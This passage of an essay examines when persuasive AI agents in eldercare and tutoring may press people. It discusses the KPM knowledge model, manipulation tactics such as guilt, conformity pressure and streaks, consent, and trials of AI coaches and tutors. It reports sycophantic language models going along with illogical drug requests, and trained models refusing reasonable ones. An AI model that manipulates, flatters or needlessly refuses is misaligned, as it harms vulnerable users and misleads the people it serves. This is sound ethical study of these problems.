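An operator could instead forbid certain tactics. Such a ban would apply to what the resident hears, wherever the agent got its information. It would rule out the guilt reply, which controlling user-knowledge would not, because the robot can say that the staff will feel let down without a file on the resident. But pressure to conform is one of the eight tactics in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, so a strict ban might stop the robot from telling a sociable resident that her friends are going. A ban on those eight tactics would still allow flattery and one-sided selections of true facts.

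Developers can also train models not to manipulate and then test whether the training worked. Training can change embedded knowledge that a care home cannot change through its prompt. The DeepMind researchers list several existing tests, including PersuSafety, which checks whether models refuse unethical persuasion tasks, and DarkBench, which looks for sycophancy and for tricks that keep users from leaving. They consider such tests insufficient because the success of manipulation depends on the person as well as the model. They recommend experiments with people in the fields and countries where the model will operate. A care home can hardly run such experiments itself, but it could ask its supplier for results, and it should be wary if they all come from conversations about politics.

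Another option is to ask people afterwards whether they endorse the way the agent influenced them. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum observe that people who discover they have been manipulated feel "played", which suggests asking the resident whether she minds, now that she knows why the robot mentioned her neighbours. Of all these methods, this one comes closest to the objection she might have. It also allows for differences between people, since one resident may be amused by what another finds insulting.

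The question is easy to ask badly. People in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the sycophantic AI, so it would have scored well on satisfaction ratings. The resident's answer means little unless she first learns what the robot knew and did. Even then, if her legs feel better, she may forgive a method she would have rejected in advance. A resident who tends to conform may say she doesn't mind because she can see that the manager wants that answer. Asking afterwards also can't protect the first person the agent manipulates.

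These methods work best together because they fail in different ways. A care home could remove the conformity score, forbid the robot from using guilt trips, choose a model that has done well in relevant experiments, and occasionally ask residents what they think of how the robot tries to persuade them. The KPM covers only the first of these measures, and Vonschallen and colleagues do not claim it replaces the others.

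### What a test of manipulation would need

To turn the KPM into a test, researchers would have to record more of what the agent does. Besides arguments and gestures, they could code false statements, pressure, and relevant facts that the agent had but left out. Omissions would be hard to code for an ordinary chatbot, because nobody knows everything it could have mentioned. They are easier to code in a KPM experiment, where the researchers wrote the context-knowledge and can compare it with the transcript.

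Researchers would also need to find out why the agent chose its words, and the KPM's method of changing one piece of knowledge at a time suits this well. They could generate a hundred replies for a resident who "tends to conform", a hundred for one who "makes up her own mind" and a hundred for one whose file mentions neither trait. If the agent appeals to the neighbours much more often when the resident conforms, the trait is probably causing those appeals. The researchers could then ask whether the trait gives her a better reason to go. Liking company would give her one, but a tendency to conform does not.

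An experiment could also vary what users know about the influence by telling only some participants which facts the agent has and how it uses them. If the influence disappears once people understand it, it probably depended on being hidden. This would not be conclusive, since people might also reject good advice because they resent the agent for having the information.

Finally, the outcome measure would need to take account of what the person would choose if she were well informed and had time to think, as in Tarsney's definition. One could measure whether the agent brought her closer to that choice:

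improvement = distance of initial choice from informed choice − distance of final choice from informed choice

If a person raises her cardio training from one hour to five after talking to the agent, the KPM scores this as 80%, whatever her informed choice would have been. If that choice would have been five hours, she started four hours away from it and has now reached it, an improvement of four hours. If it would have been two hours, she started one hour away and is now three hours away, so the result is −2. Establishing the informed choice takes a lot of work, and researchers would have to keep the agent's arguments from influencing the answer.

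The added measures could disagree. For example, a truthful guilt trip that gets the resident to a session she would have chosen anyway scores well on outcome and badly on pressure. More data will not resolve this, so researchers would have to decide before the experiment which results count as manipulation, and say whose definition they are using.

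## When may a healthcare agent press a patient?

Medicine had norms for influencing patients long before persuasive robots existed. These norms matter more because the EU's ban on manipulative AI leaves room for lawful medical treatment, so much depends on what health professionals consider proper. But the norms are much clearer about consent to an operation than about everyday encouragement, such as urging a patient to get out of a chair.

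### Consent and everyday refusals

The best-known framework is in Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979. It sets out four principles, none of which always outranks the others: respecting patients' autonomy, doing them good (beneficence), avoiding harm, and justice. A robot that leaves as soon as the resident says "I don't feel like it" respects her choice but doesn't help her legs, while continuing to ask may help them more but disturb her.

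Informed consent is the usual way to respect autonomy. A patient's consent is valid if she can make the decision, has the relevant information, understands it and agrees voluntarily. Under the American Medical Association's code of ethics, doctors should explain the burdens, risks and expected benefits of every option, including going without treatment. An agent whose goal is attendance could easily fall short of this standard. A doctor who followed the code would tell the resident what she risks by staying in her chair today, which may be very little.

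Faden and Beauchamp argue in their 1986 book on informed consent that an agreement can be voluntary despite some manipulation, as long as the person could easily have resisted it. So a compliment or a second request need not invalidate the resident's consent. But some people find it harder to resist than others, and a conformity score roughly measures this difference. A robot that presses harder on people with high scores is therefore pressing those whose agreement is least likely to be voluntary.

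The resident doesn't sign a consent form before each walk down the corridor. She probably agreed to a course of physiotherapy months ago, and since then she has either got up each morning or said no. Her earlier agreement gives the robot a good reason to remind her, and perhaps to ask what has changed, but it doesn't override today's refusal.

The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on AI for health puts protecting autonomy first among its six principles. Under this principle, people should remain in control of medical decisions, and patients must give valid informed consent. The WHO's 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which include today's chatbots, lists manipulation among the risks when patients use such systems on their own. The guidance is sound, but it is too general for a care home to use in deciding how often its robot may ask.

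### Steering patients for their own good

*Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) uses a common definition of paternalism as infringing someone's freedom or autonomy to benefit or protect her. Philosophers usually object less to "soft" paternalism, which interferes only when a choice isn't properly informed or voluntary. In John Stuart Mill's example, a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may seize him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If he knows about the danger and still wants to cross, Mill would generally let him. By the same reasoning, a robot may make sure that the resident knows what the session is for, but overriding her once she knows would be "hard" paternalism.

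Nudges are hard to classify because they don't override anyone's choice. Thaler and Sunstein argue that some influence is unavoidable, since every choice has to be presented in some way. The robot has to open with something, and "You're down for ten o'clock, is that still all right?" is no less natural than "Would you like to sign up for ten o'clock?", though the first will probably get more people to the session.

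Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch replied in 2010 that having some effect on a choice differs from designing that effect to exploit flaws in how people decide. In their view, this kind of nudge reduces a person's control over how she evaluates her options, even if she keeps all of them. Cohen, who denies that manipulation is typically bad, argues that some medical nudges can serve a patient's good without undermining her informed consent.

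Thaler and Sunstein suggest that nobody should use a nudge they would be unwilling to defend openly to the people it affects. The ten o'clock default passes this test easily, because a care home manager could tell the residents about it and few would mind. She would have a harder time explaining that the robot mentions the neighbours only to residents who score high on conformity.

### Asking for the patient's own reasons

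In motivational interviewing, the counsellor tries to avoid the dispute by getting the patient to supply the reasons to change. The psychologist William Miller described the method in 1983, after working with problem drinkers, and developed it with Stephen Rollnick. People who are unsure about changing tend to defend whichever side the counsellor attacks, so a lecture against drinking makes them argue for it. The counsellor therefore asks open questions, reflects the answers back, and listens for "change talk", which is anything the patient says in favour of changing.

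In one technique, the counsellor asks the client to rate how important a change is to her, from 0 to 10. If she says 4, the counsellor asks why she chose 4 and not 1. To answer, she has to give reasons for the change, whereas "Why not 10?" would bring out her reasons against it. The counsellor also asks permission before offering information, and afterwards asks what she makes of it.

A robot could similarly ask the resident what she would like to be able to do by the summer and, when she says she wants to walk to the garden by herself, ask what would help. One advantage over reading her file is that she knows where the robot got the information. One of Zhong and Schmiedel's interviewees also said that a robot should learn about someone by talking with her, since it is irritating when it already knows where she lives.

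Language models may be able to hold such conversations. *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach*, a review of AI coaching, describes an analysis of 4,352 messages between 38 students and a wellbeing coach built on a language model. Nearly a third of what the students wrote showed some form of agency or autonomy, but this doesn't show that the coach made them more autonomous.

The objection is that motivational interviewing also steers the client. The counsellor chooses which of the client's thoughts to repeat, picking up every remark in favour of exercise and letting the others pass. Once the client has said aloud that she wants to walk to the garden, Cialdini's principle of consistency suggests that she will feel pressure to do it. She may also notice this influence less than she would notice an argument. On the hidden-influence account, motivational interviewing could therefore be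 more suspect than telling her that exercise is good for her.

This is partly right, but the method differs from a trick because the reasons it draws out really are hers. Miller and Rollnick also accept that it steers the client in a particular direction, and they limit its use. They recommend neutrality for decisions such as whether to donate a kidney. They also hold that a counsellor should not strategically draw out a client's reasons for one side when he has a personal stake that may conflict with her interests, especially if he also has power over her. These limits seem more useful for AI agents than the technique itself, because whoever runs a robot may have a stake in whether the resident exercises, even though the robot has none.

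### Three attempts

Care staff have to decide every day how hard to try after a refusal. In *Knowledge-based design requirements for persuasive generative social robots in eldercare*, Vonschallen, Zumthor and colleagues (2025) interviewed caregivers and therapists to find out what a robot should know in order to encourage residents of a Swiss eldercare facility to attend physiotherapy.

Vonschallen and colleagues report that the robot's self-knowledge should include its role as a caregiver's assistant and an assertive but polite personality. Its context-knowledge should cover the benefits of therapy, the facility's routines and the news. It should also have information about the resident's biography, emotions and health. Health information is the easiest to justify, because without it the robot has no basis for deciding when to stop. The interviews record what experienced staff expect to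 work, which may differ from what does work.

The professionals also had a rule for refusals, which Vonschallen and colleagues used to judge the robot in their physiotherapy dialogues. An agent should make three attempts before giving up, and it should not try to persuade a patient when doing so could cause physical harm. Elsewhere in the paper, the rule is "at least three" attempts, which sets no limit on the number of attempts.

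A healthcare agent can have good reason to persist. Low mood often takes away the wish to do things that would relieve it, and one established treatment for depression, behavioural activation, has people plan activities and carry them out before they feel like it. A resident who says no may be glad that someone asked again two hours later. Her first "no" may also mean that she is tired, that her knee hurts or that she didn't catch the question. A robot that left at once would never find out, so leaving may not respect her autonomy.

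The case against pressing a patient is that repeating a request works even if the repetition adds nothing. Suppose a resident has a one-in-five chance of agreeing to physiotherapy each time the robot asks, whatever it says. She goes 20% of the time if it makes one request and about 49% of the time if it makes three (1 − 0.8³). Attendance more than doubles, although she has heard no new reason to go and thinks no better of physiotherapy. Real people are less predictable, and some would get more stubborn with each request, but a care home that looked only at attendance could not tell the effect of repetition from that of good motivation.

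At two sessions a week, three attempts per session also add up to 312 requests a year. If the robot then reports the refusal to a nurse who makes her own attempts, the resident has to say no five or six times to spend one morning in her chair. At some point it becomes rational for her to go just to get some quiet, like the parent who buys the phone.

The content of each attempt therefore seems to matter more than the number of attempts. Asking what is wrong, offering a shorter session and mentioning that today's exercises are for the legs each give the resident something new to consider. Saying "Come on, it'll do you good" three times is nagging. A workable version of the rule might allow at most three attempts, require each to add a question, a fact or a changed offer, and have the robot stop earlier if the resident says that she has decided. The robot could follow this more easily than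 an instruction to be sensitive, and staff could check a transcript to see whether it had.

There is little direct evidence on the right amount of pressure. In a master's thesis, *How much persuasiveness is too much*, Stöckli (2024) ran a simulation with GPT-4 and found that too much persuasiveness provoked resistance in synthetic users, while too little left them unmotivated. Because the users were synthetic, the result may mostly reflect descriptions of the elderly in a language model's training data.

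The exception for physical harm is sensible but narrow. It doesn't cover a resident who finds group exercise humiliating, or one who dreads the robot's visits. It also requires someone to judge whether a session could hurt the resident. If she has a painful knee, a physiotherapist who knows her condition should make that judgment, so the robot would do better to refer the question than to treat her pain as an objection to overcome.

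### What residents wanted

The three-attempt rule is based on interviews with people who motivate patients. Zhong and Schmiedel, the latter a co-author of the KPM, also included the people being motivated. They held interviews and focus groups with five nursing-home residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders about a robot that would remind residents of therapy appointments and accompany them there.

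Zhong and Schmiedel found that every group except the residents stressed that the robot should try to motivate someone before accepting a refusal. One therapist said that staff always try "at least twice" and then judge whether another two sentences would be worthwhile, but doubted that a robot could recognise such nuances. Everyone agreed that the resident should have the final say. Only five residents took part, so their silence on motivation proves little, and they may not have thought of it. Still, the support for pressing residents came from people whom the robot would not press.

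The residents talked more about controlling their contact with the robot. Some were happy for it to knock and come in, while another wanted it to ask permission first. One did not want to deal with it every day. Another wanted to go back to her room alone after therapy so as not to "burden" the robot too much. Her concern for the robot suggests that it could easily sway her by sounding disappointed.

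The groups also disagreed about personal information. A few caregivers, therapists and relatives would let the robot mention a resident's progress in therapy to motivate her. But one caregiver warned against misusing health information in this way, and one therapist would have denied the robot access to it. These objections are in tension with the other interview study, in which professionals wanted the robot to know about health, emotions and biography. A compromise would be to let the robot use health information to decide when to stop, but not to find better arguments for going.

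When a resident refuses, caregivers and therapists want the robot to tell them so that they can step in if necessary. This is an important safeguard for a resident who is unwell or confused. However, one resident was convinced that anything she told the robot would stay confidential, while caregivers made an exception to confidentiality for residents' physical and mental condition. If the robot is going to report that she seems low, she should know this before she confides in it.

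### Attendance and health

Pressing a patient for her own good is justified only if it does her good, so researchers need to measure health or wellbeing separately from compliance. Compliance is whether she did what the agent asked, such as starting a programme, attending a session or taking a tablet. If the aim is stronger legs, a physiotherapist can count how often the resident stands up from a chair in 30 seconds. If the aim is wellbeing, the WHO-5 questionnaire gives a score from 0 to 100, based on five answers about how often in the past two weeks she has felt, for instance, cheerful or calm. Her chair-stand count could rise while her wellbeing score falls if she has come to dread the mornings.

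A recent diabetes-prevention trial shows how far compliance and health can diverge. *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program* (Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues, 2025) compared two programmes to which 368 patients with prediabetes and excess weight were referred. One was a fully automated app that sent personalised notifications every day, and the other used human coaches. The table gives the results as reported in two later reviews, *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* and *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*.

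| Outcome | AI programme | Human coaches |
|---|---|---|
| Started the programme | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| Completed it | 63.9% | 50.3% |
| Lost at least 5% of their weight | 16.9% | 20.0% |
| Met a combined goal for weight, activity and blood sugar | 31.7% | 31.9% |

Clearly more people started and finished the app programme than the one with human coaches, but they ended up no healthier. Judging the programmes by completion alone would have favoured the app, and completing an app may demand less than completing a course of meetings. The result is still good news for AI coaching, since an automated programme that does about as well as human coaches can reach people who have no coach. The trial had no group without a programme, so we cannot tell how much either one helped.

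Confidence can also rise without health improving. *Artificial intelligence applications in exercise and physical activity for public health* describes an earlier trial in which 333 adults with high blood pressure received either an AI coaching app or a simple tracking app. The coached group became more confident about controlling their blood pressure, but after six months their blood pressure was only 2 points lower than the other group's, a difference that could be due to chance.

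Results for therapy chatbots are more encouraging for depression. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among participants with depression in a trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot. This figure compares participants with themselves before treatment, and some would have improved anyway. Of the 210 people in the trial, 106 used the chatbot and the rest were on a waiting list, without the attention or hope that comes with being treated. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, which pools several trials, found a smaller benefit for depression, of 0.4 standard deviations, and practically none for anxiety.

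ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026), however, reports a more recent trial in which university students who used a conversational AI had lower anxiety after 12 weeks than students in face-to-face group therapy. Students who felt a stronger working bond with the AI also used it more, and the bond was indirectly associated with improvement. The attachment that worries critics of companion chatbots may therefore help therapeutic ones work.

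### Agreeing too readily

An agent can also fail a patient by not pressing her enough. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, tested whether language models would go along with medical requests that made no sense. They used 50 pairs of drug names, with both names in each pair referring to the same drug. A typical request is to explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, a brand of acetaminophen. An earlier study had shown that the models could match such names almost perfectly.

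Three GPT-4-generation models complied with all 50 requests. Of the two Llama models, the smaller complied with 47 and the larger refused 21. When the researchers told the models they could refuse and reminded them to recall the facts about the drugs first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 47 of the 50 and gave the right reason.

Companies have since replaced these models, but the result matters for the KPM because the models already had the knowledge they needed. Giving an agent accurate facts should stop it from inventing a menu, but may not stop it from agreeing with a patient who is wrong about them. If the resident says that exercise wears out old knees, a sycophantic robot might agree. She would feel respected, but she would have based her choice on a falsehood that the robot could have corrected.

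Chen and colleagues also trained two of the models on 300 examples of refusing illogical requests. GPT-4o-mini then refused all 100 illogical requests about cancer drugs, compared with 12 before. But it complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests, and the Llama model with 12 of 20. The researchers say the training did not make the models refuse too much, but this many refusals of reasonable requests seems a considerable drawback in a clinic.

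In some conditions, comforting a patient does harm. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* gives the example of a patient who asks whether he could have caught HIV from a door handle. A skilled therapist wants him to discover that what he fears does not happen. A sycophantic model may instead list unlikely ways he could have been infected and then soothe him, which treats the fear as reasonable and helps to keep it going. The therapist has to withhold the reassurance he wants, even though the wrong response would score higher on a satisfaction rating taken straight after the conversation.

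### Comforting falsehoods

Correcting people is harder to defend when they have dementia. Suppose another resident asks the robot every morning when her husband, who died six years ago, is coming. Each time she is told the truth, she may feel she is hearing it for the first time, and by the afternoon she will have forgotten it but still be distressed.

Care workers already face a version of this with robot cats and dogs, which residents often take for real animals. Iversen, Persson and Thunman interviewed staff and visited nursing homes, and found that some staff tell the truth, some stay vague and some lie. Staying vague is often the best choice for a talking robot as well. The reply "You're thinking about him this morning. What was he like?" is not false, and it lets her talk about him, which is probably what she wants.

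If vague answers fail and she is frightened, a comforting lie from someone who knows her may be the kindest option. Building such lies into a robot would be harder to justify, because it may not be able to detect who has dementia or who is having a clear day. The purpose of the lie also matters. "He'll be here later" is at least meant only to calm her, while "He's waiting for you in the therapy room" uses her grief to get her to the exercise group, where she will find that he isn't there.

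Dementia doesn't make her refusals meaningless either. Clinicians assess capacity for each decision separately, and someone who can no longer manage her money may still know that she dislikes being made to exercise. If she can't follow the reasons for a session, the robot can't persuade her rationally, and each of its three attempts would only pressure her. It should probably ask once, pleasantly, and leave any further encouragement to someone who can read her expression.

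### Attachment, captivity and other people's targets

A robot that visits every morning may become company for a resident. Zhong and Schmiedel warn designers to prevent residents from becoming emotionally attached to a robot that is always available. That may be too strict for a lonely person, and the student trial suggests that some attachment helps. The American Psychological Association's 2025 health advisory on chatbots and wellness apps is more moderate, warning against unhealthy dependence and against using these tools in place of a qualified professional. For a robot that encourages exercise, a clear boundary would be never to use the relationship as a reason to exercise. For example, it would not say "I'd be sad to walk there without you," which is false and works best on the residents with the fewest other visitors.

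The resident can't easily get away from the robot, either. A user who dislikes a coaching app can delete it, but the resident lives where the robot works and depends on the people who sent it. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, names care-home residents among the patients who may be particularly vulnerable to pressure. This is a reason to let her refuse the conversation as well as the session. She could tell the robot not to come in before noon, or not to come at all, and a person would remind her instead. Being able to refuse the conversation matters even more on a locked psychiatric ward, where a patient may reasonably suspect that the staff will take her refusals into account when they decide whether she can go home.

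Finally, the agent may serve someone else's goal. Suppose a clinic gets paid for each session a patient attends, or an insurer saves money when patients choose the cheaper of two treatments. The American Medical Association's principles put responsibility to the patient first while a doctor is caring for her, and Miller and Rollnick's limits would forbid drawing out only the reasons that suit the insurer. At the least, the agent should tell the patient who runs it and what they gain from her choice. Disclosure alone is a weak remedy, though, since she may have no other clinic to go to.

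The KPM's method could help to detect such a conflict. Researchers could add one sentence about the payment to the agent's context-knowledge and see whether the agent accepts fewer refusals. But a target can influence an agent without appearing in its prompt. If a manager keeps rewording the instructions until attendance goes up, he may end up with a robot that wears people down, even though every instruction sounds friendly. To notice the problem, someone reviewing the prompt would have to ask what the manager was measuring, and whether anyone had counted how often the residents could stand up from their chairs.

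## When may a teaching agent press a student?

A teacher's job is to change what people believe and how they think, whereas a care-home robot has done its job if a resident's legs get stronger, even if the resident never learns why the exercises work. Teachers often have to start before their students can judge the reasons for what they are taught, since a six-year-old can't check that "sh" stands for the sound the teacher makes. But a good teacher also leaves students better able to judge for themselves, including whether the teacher was right.

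This complicates Tarsney's test, which depends on what someone would endorse if she were well informed and had time to think. Teaching changes how a student thinks, so it also changes what she would endorse. *The Limits of Indoctrination Talk* (2026), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, makes a similar point about critics who expect students to weigh everything in a classroom with an open mind, an ability that teaching is supposed to develop.

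### Teaching and indoctrination

Philosophers of education have long tried to distinguish teaching from indoctrination. In *Indoctrination*, Ranalli (2022) sorts their theories by what the teacher teaches, how she teaches it and what effect the teaching has.

The first kind of theory defines indoctrination as teaching students an ideology. But lessons on why democracy is just also promote an ideology, and few people call ordinary civics lessons indoctrination. The theory also implies that a mathematics tutor could not indoctrinate students, however it behaved.

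One theory defines indoctrination by its method, as getting students to believe things without enabling them to evaluate those beliefs rationally. This resembles the idea that manipulation bypasses reason, and it has similar problems. A skilled indoctrinator may teach students arguments for a doctrine and rebuttals to its critics, so that the students can reason about it at length. Teachers also sometimes have to get students to accept basic principles of reasoning before any debate can start.

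Ranalli defends a theory of indoctrination based on its effects. He argues that it makes people dogmatic, so that they dismiss challenges they ought to consider. He accepts that, on this theory, some indoctrination may be harmless, as when a child learns that the Earth is round and never takes the alternative seriously.

Small children make the problem harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Education* (2008) explains that they have no choice but to believe without evidence, so indoctrination can seem both bad and unavoidable. Harvey Siegel's solution is to let teachers teach some things without giving reasons, provided they also encourage students to evaluate everything critically, including those things.

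Siegel's condition suits AI tutors well because people can test whether a tutor meets it. A tutor may state a formula without proving it, but when the student asks "How do you know?", it should help her find out. It should also get her to check its answers. Israel Scheffler wanted schools to make learners as self-sufficient as possible, but a company that charges for a tutor by the month has a reason to want students to stay dependent on it.

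### Pressure and the wish to learn

A study agent mostly presses a student to make an effort, such as sitting down to work or doing another exercise, rather than to believe something. Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed from the 1970s on, is about this kind of influence. According to the theory, people need to feel that their actions are their own (autonomy), that they are good at something (competence) and close to others (relatedness).

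In the theory, motivation is intrinsic when someone does something because she finds it interesting. Other motives differ in how far she has made them her own. A student might revise statistics to win a prize, or because she would feel guilty if she didn't, or because she wants to become a psychologist and knows she will need it. In the last case she may revise willingly even if she finds statistics dull, so supporting her autonomy doesn't require leaving her alone.

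Pressing a student can succeed at first but reduce the student's motivation later. In 1999 Deci, Ryan and Richard Koestner pooled 128 experiments in which people did a task and then had free time. Those who had been rewarded for the task did less of it in their free time, by 0.40 standard deviations, while those who had received positive feedback did more, by 0.33. Judy Cameron and David Pierce, who reviewed much of the same research, think rewards do harm only under particular conditions. They are partly right, because a reward can't reduce an interest the student never had.

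Deci and colleagues also studied how to ask people to do something boring. In a 1994 experiment, people pressed a key whenever a dot of light appeared on a screen. The experimenters gave some of them a reason for the task, admitted that it might be dull, or worded the request as a choice rather than an obligation. People who received more of these supports tended to do more of the task later, when they were free to stop. A study agent could easily do all three. But watching for dots has little value in itself, so the same method might get people to adopt a goal that mainly serves someone else.

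### What students and lecturers wanted

For *Knowledge-Based Design Requirements for Generative Social Robots in Higher Education* (2026), Vonschallen, Oberle and colleagues asked six students and six lecturers in Switzerland and Germany about a small desktop robot that would help students study lecture slides at home. They derived twelve requirements, four for each of the KPM's three kinds of knowledge. These include knowledge of the robot's role, the student's goals and progress, and the course materials.

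Everyone wanted the robot to be somewhat assertive and motivate students, but they disagreed about how hard it should push. Two students and three lecturers preferred a robot that pushes, while two other students found this intrusive. One of those two wanted it to be "persuasive, but not pushy" and to accept the answer after trying once or twice. Care staff recommended more attempts, three, for physiotherapy. The person asking for fewer is again someone the robot would press. Another student would accept reminders, but "not at six in the morning and not at eleven at night".

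All twelve also wanted accurate information. Two students said the robot should ask before it looks anything up online, so that they know when an answer comes from outside the course. Several participants wanted students to give informed consent before the robot uses their data, and to be able to refuse.

The robot should advise students without deciding for them. Three students said they must be able to interrupt it and switch it off at any time. One added that even if the robot plays the examiner, "I should always be able to say that I'm done studying." Participants also wanted it to complement study groups rather than replace them. One lecturer, who already sees students spend their breaks looking at their phones, feared that a robot would reduce contact further.

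All six students and two of the lecturers thought the robot should belong mainly to students. Most of the students and one lecturer did not want lecturers to set compulsory tasks through it, and another student objected to its use for controlling students. Limiting lecturers' control is a sensible safeguard, because a lecturer who marks the exam has power over the student. A study partner's suggestion becomes closer to an order if the student suspects her lecturer will hear that she refused.

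Participants disagreed most clearly about whether the robot should detect emotions. Half of them wanted it to understand how students feel, but one student found emotion detection too intrusive and one lecturer saw little use in it. Another lecturer wanted the robot to infer her motivation from her answers and "bring me to a desired level". She was imagining herself as the learner, so presumably she would choose the level. This would be much more worrying if the university or the software company chose it.

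Vonschallen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet built and tested a robot to these requirements. Some of the requirements may not help. Most participants wanted the robot to match its teaching to the student's "learning type", but when Harold Pashler and colleagues reviewed the research on learning styles in 2008, they found almost no good evidence that such matching improves learning. Participants also wanted the robot to be a friendly study buddy and to avoid emotional attachment, which may be hard to combine.

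Vonschallen and colleagues also suggest that a second language model could adjust the robot's assertiveness to the student's progress and upcoming deadlines. The robot would then push hardest just before exams, when students are already under the most pressure.

### When the tutor is gone

If teaching should leave students better able to manage by themselves, researchers have to test them without the tutor. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with a standard chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints without giving away the answer, and the rest without AI. The table compares both AI groups with the group without AI. The hint-giving tutor's result on the later test comes from KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study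 Assistant Do Worse on Tests*.

| Tool | Practice problems | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% better | About the same |

Bastani and colleagues explain that pupils used the standard chatbot as a "crutch". A company that looked only at the practice scores would have thought both tools were a great success. But even pupils who used the hint-giving tutor did no better on the test than those who had practised by themselves, so that tool only avoided harm.

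GPT-4 is now an old model, and results from newer trials look better. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) gave 2,383 people, mostly aged 18 to 23, a practice test for the GRE, an American graduate school admissions exam. Each participant then spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with a human tutor or watching unrelated videos, and took a second test without help. The AI tutors raised scores by 6.15 percentage points more than the videos did, or between one and a half and two extra correct answers out of 27. Human tutors raised scores by an average of 0.58 points more than AI tutors, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

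This shows that students can learn something from an AI tutor that they can use without it. But the second test came straight after the hour, so it doesn't show how much they remembered a month later. The study also compared the tutor with watching unrelated videos, which is easier to beat than the practice done by the Turkish pupils who had no AI.

*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) compared an AI tutoring platform with pupils' usual revision for GCSE science exams, which English pupils take at about sixteen. Pupils with the platform averaged 13.95 marks on a later test, against 11.39 for those who revised as usual, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations. However, 30.7% of the pupils never took the later test, and the dropout rate was higher in the group without the platform, which may have distorted the result.

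The LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, tested whether learning carried over to new material in a trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Pupils tutored by an AI solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for pupils with human tutors. Human tutors checked the AI's messages before pupils saw them, so the trial doesn't show what the AI would have achieved alone.

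There is less evidence on motivation. In a 2025 trial by Gregory Kestin and colleagues, 194 Harvard physics students rated their motivation at 3.4 out of 5 with an AI tutor and 3.1 in an ordinary class. The difference is small, and a rating given straight after a lesson doesn't show whether a student will open the textbook next week. Researchers could record what students do when nobody is asking them to do anything, as the reward experiments did.

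Students also need to notice when the AI tutor is wrong, which even human teachers find hard. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested human tutors and online crowd workers on decisions about tutoring. When the AI suggested a wrong answer without explaining it, tutors also got the question wrong 66% of the time and crowd workers 76% of the time. People who saw no suggestion made fewer of these mistakes. A student who is new to the subject will probably find such errors even harder to spot.

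These trials varied the kind of help students had, but not how hard the agent pressed them. The Turkish result does support one form of pressure, refusing to give the answer until the student has tried. This may annoy her, but it withholds only what would stop her from learning. It is easier to justify than pressing her to continue when she has had enough.

### The night before the exam

Suppose a university student has a statistics exam at nine tomorrow morning. She has been doing practice questions with a study agent since six, and at half past ten she types that she is done for tonight. The agent could reply in any of these ways:

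| Approach | Reply |
|---|---|
| True reminder | "You got two of your last five questions on confidence intervals right." |
| Her own goal | "On Monday you planned to finish ten sets, and you've done eight. Do you still want to?" |
| Praise | "You're a natural at this! Just one more set." |
| Guilt | "Your lecturer has put so much into this course. Are you really giving up?" |
| Streak | "If you stop now, you'll lose your 23-day streak." |

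From the true reminder, she may decide that twenty more minutes on confidence intervals would be worthwhile, or that the topic is only a small part of the exam. But the reminder leaves out the reasons to go to bed. Cari Gillen-O'Neel and colleagues had 535 American high school students keep diaries for two weeks, and found that students who gave up sleep to study more than usual tended to have more academic trouble the next day. An honest reminder at half past ten would mention sleep as well. The agent could also say that she got more questions wrong after ten than before, if that is true.

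Reminding her of her own goal also seems fair, because the agent asks whether she still has it. She set it on Monday, before she knew how tired she would be. Saying "But you promised" would use the same goal to make her feel inconsistent, which is how Cialdini's principle of consistency can work against someone. If she had asked the agent on Monday to argue with her when she tried to stop early, it could reasonably press her once or twice, but she must still be able to switch it off.

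The value of praise depends on what the student learns from it. "You solved both regression problems without a hint" is useful if it is true, because it shows her which topic she can leave. "You're a natural" gives her no reason to do another set, and it is false if she keeps getting the questions wrong. Ryan found in 1982 that telling students they were doing as they should left them less intrinsically motivated than simply informing them of how they did. So even accurate praise can pressure a student if the agent attaches a demand to it.

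The guilt reply is the worst of the five. The student owes her lecturer no further practice tonight, and if the reply works, she will be studying to get rid of a bad feeling. The reply could also make her more anxious before the exam.

The streak is harder to judge, because it really will end if she stops. But the designer created that loss, and it has nothing to do with what she knows about statistics. By Cialdini's test, the agent is manufacturing a reason rather than uncovering one. She might keep the streak alive by answering one easy question just before midnight, which would help the company's usage figures more than her exam result. Some students choose streaks to build a habit. For them, the agent could show the count on request, allow a pause before an exam, and leave the streak out of any argument about stopping.

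None of the five replies teaches her to decide better next time. The agent could instead ask her to name the topic she feels least sure of and try one question on it without hints. She would learn whether she is ready and how to check for herself before her next exam. If she then went to bed, the agent would get no credit under the KPM's measure of persuasion effectiveness.

### Stricter rules for children

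Children are easier to press than university students. In a 2018 experiment by Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues, adults and children judged the lengths of lines after three small robots all gave the same wrong answer. Adults resisted the robots, but children aged seven to nine made more mistakes than when they were alone, and about three quarters of their wrong answers matched the robots'. A robot that tells an eight-year-old that everyone else has finished may therefore sway her more than it would an adult.

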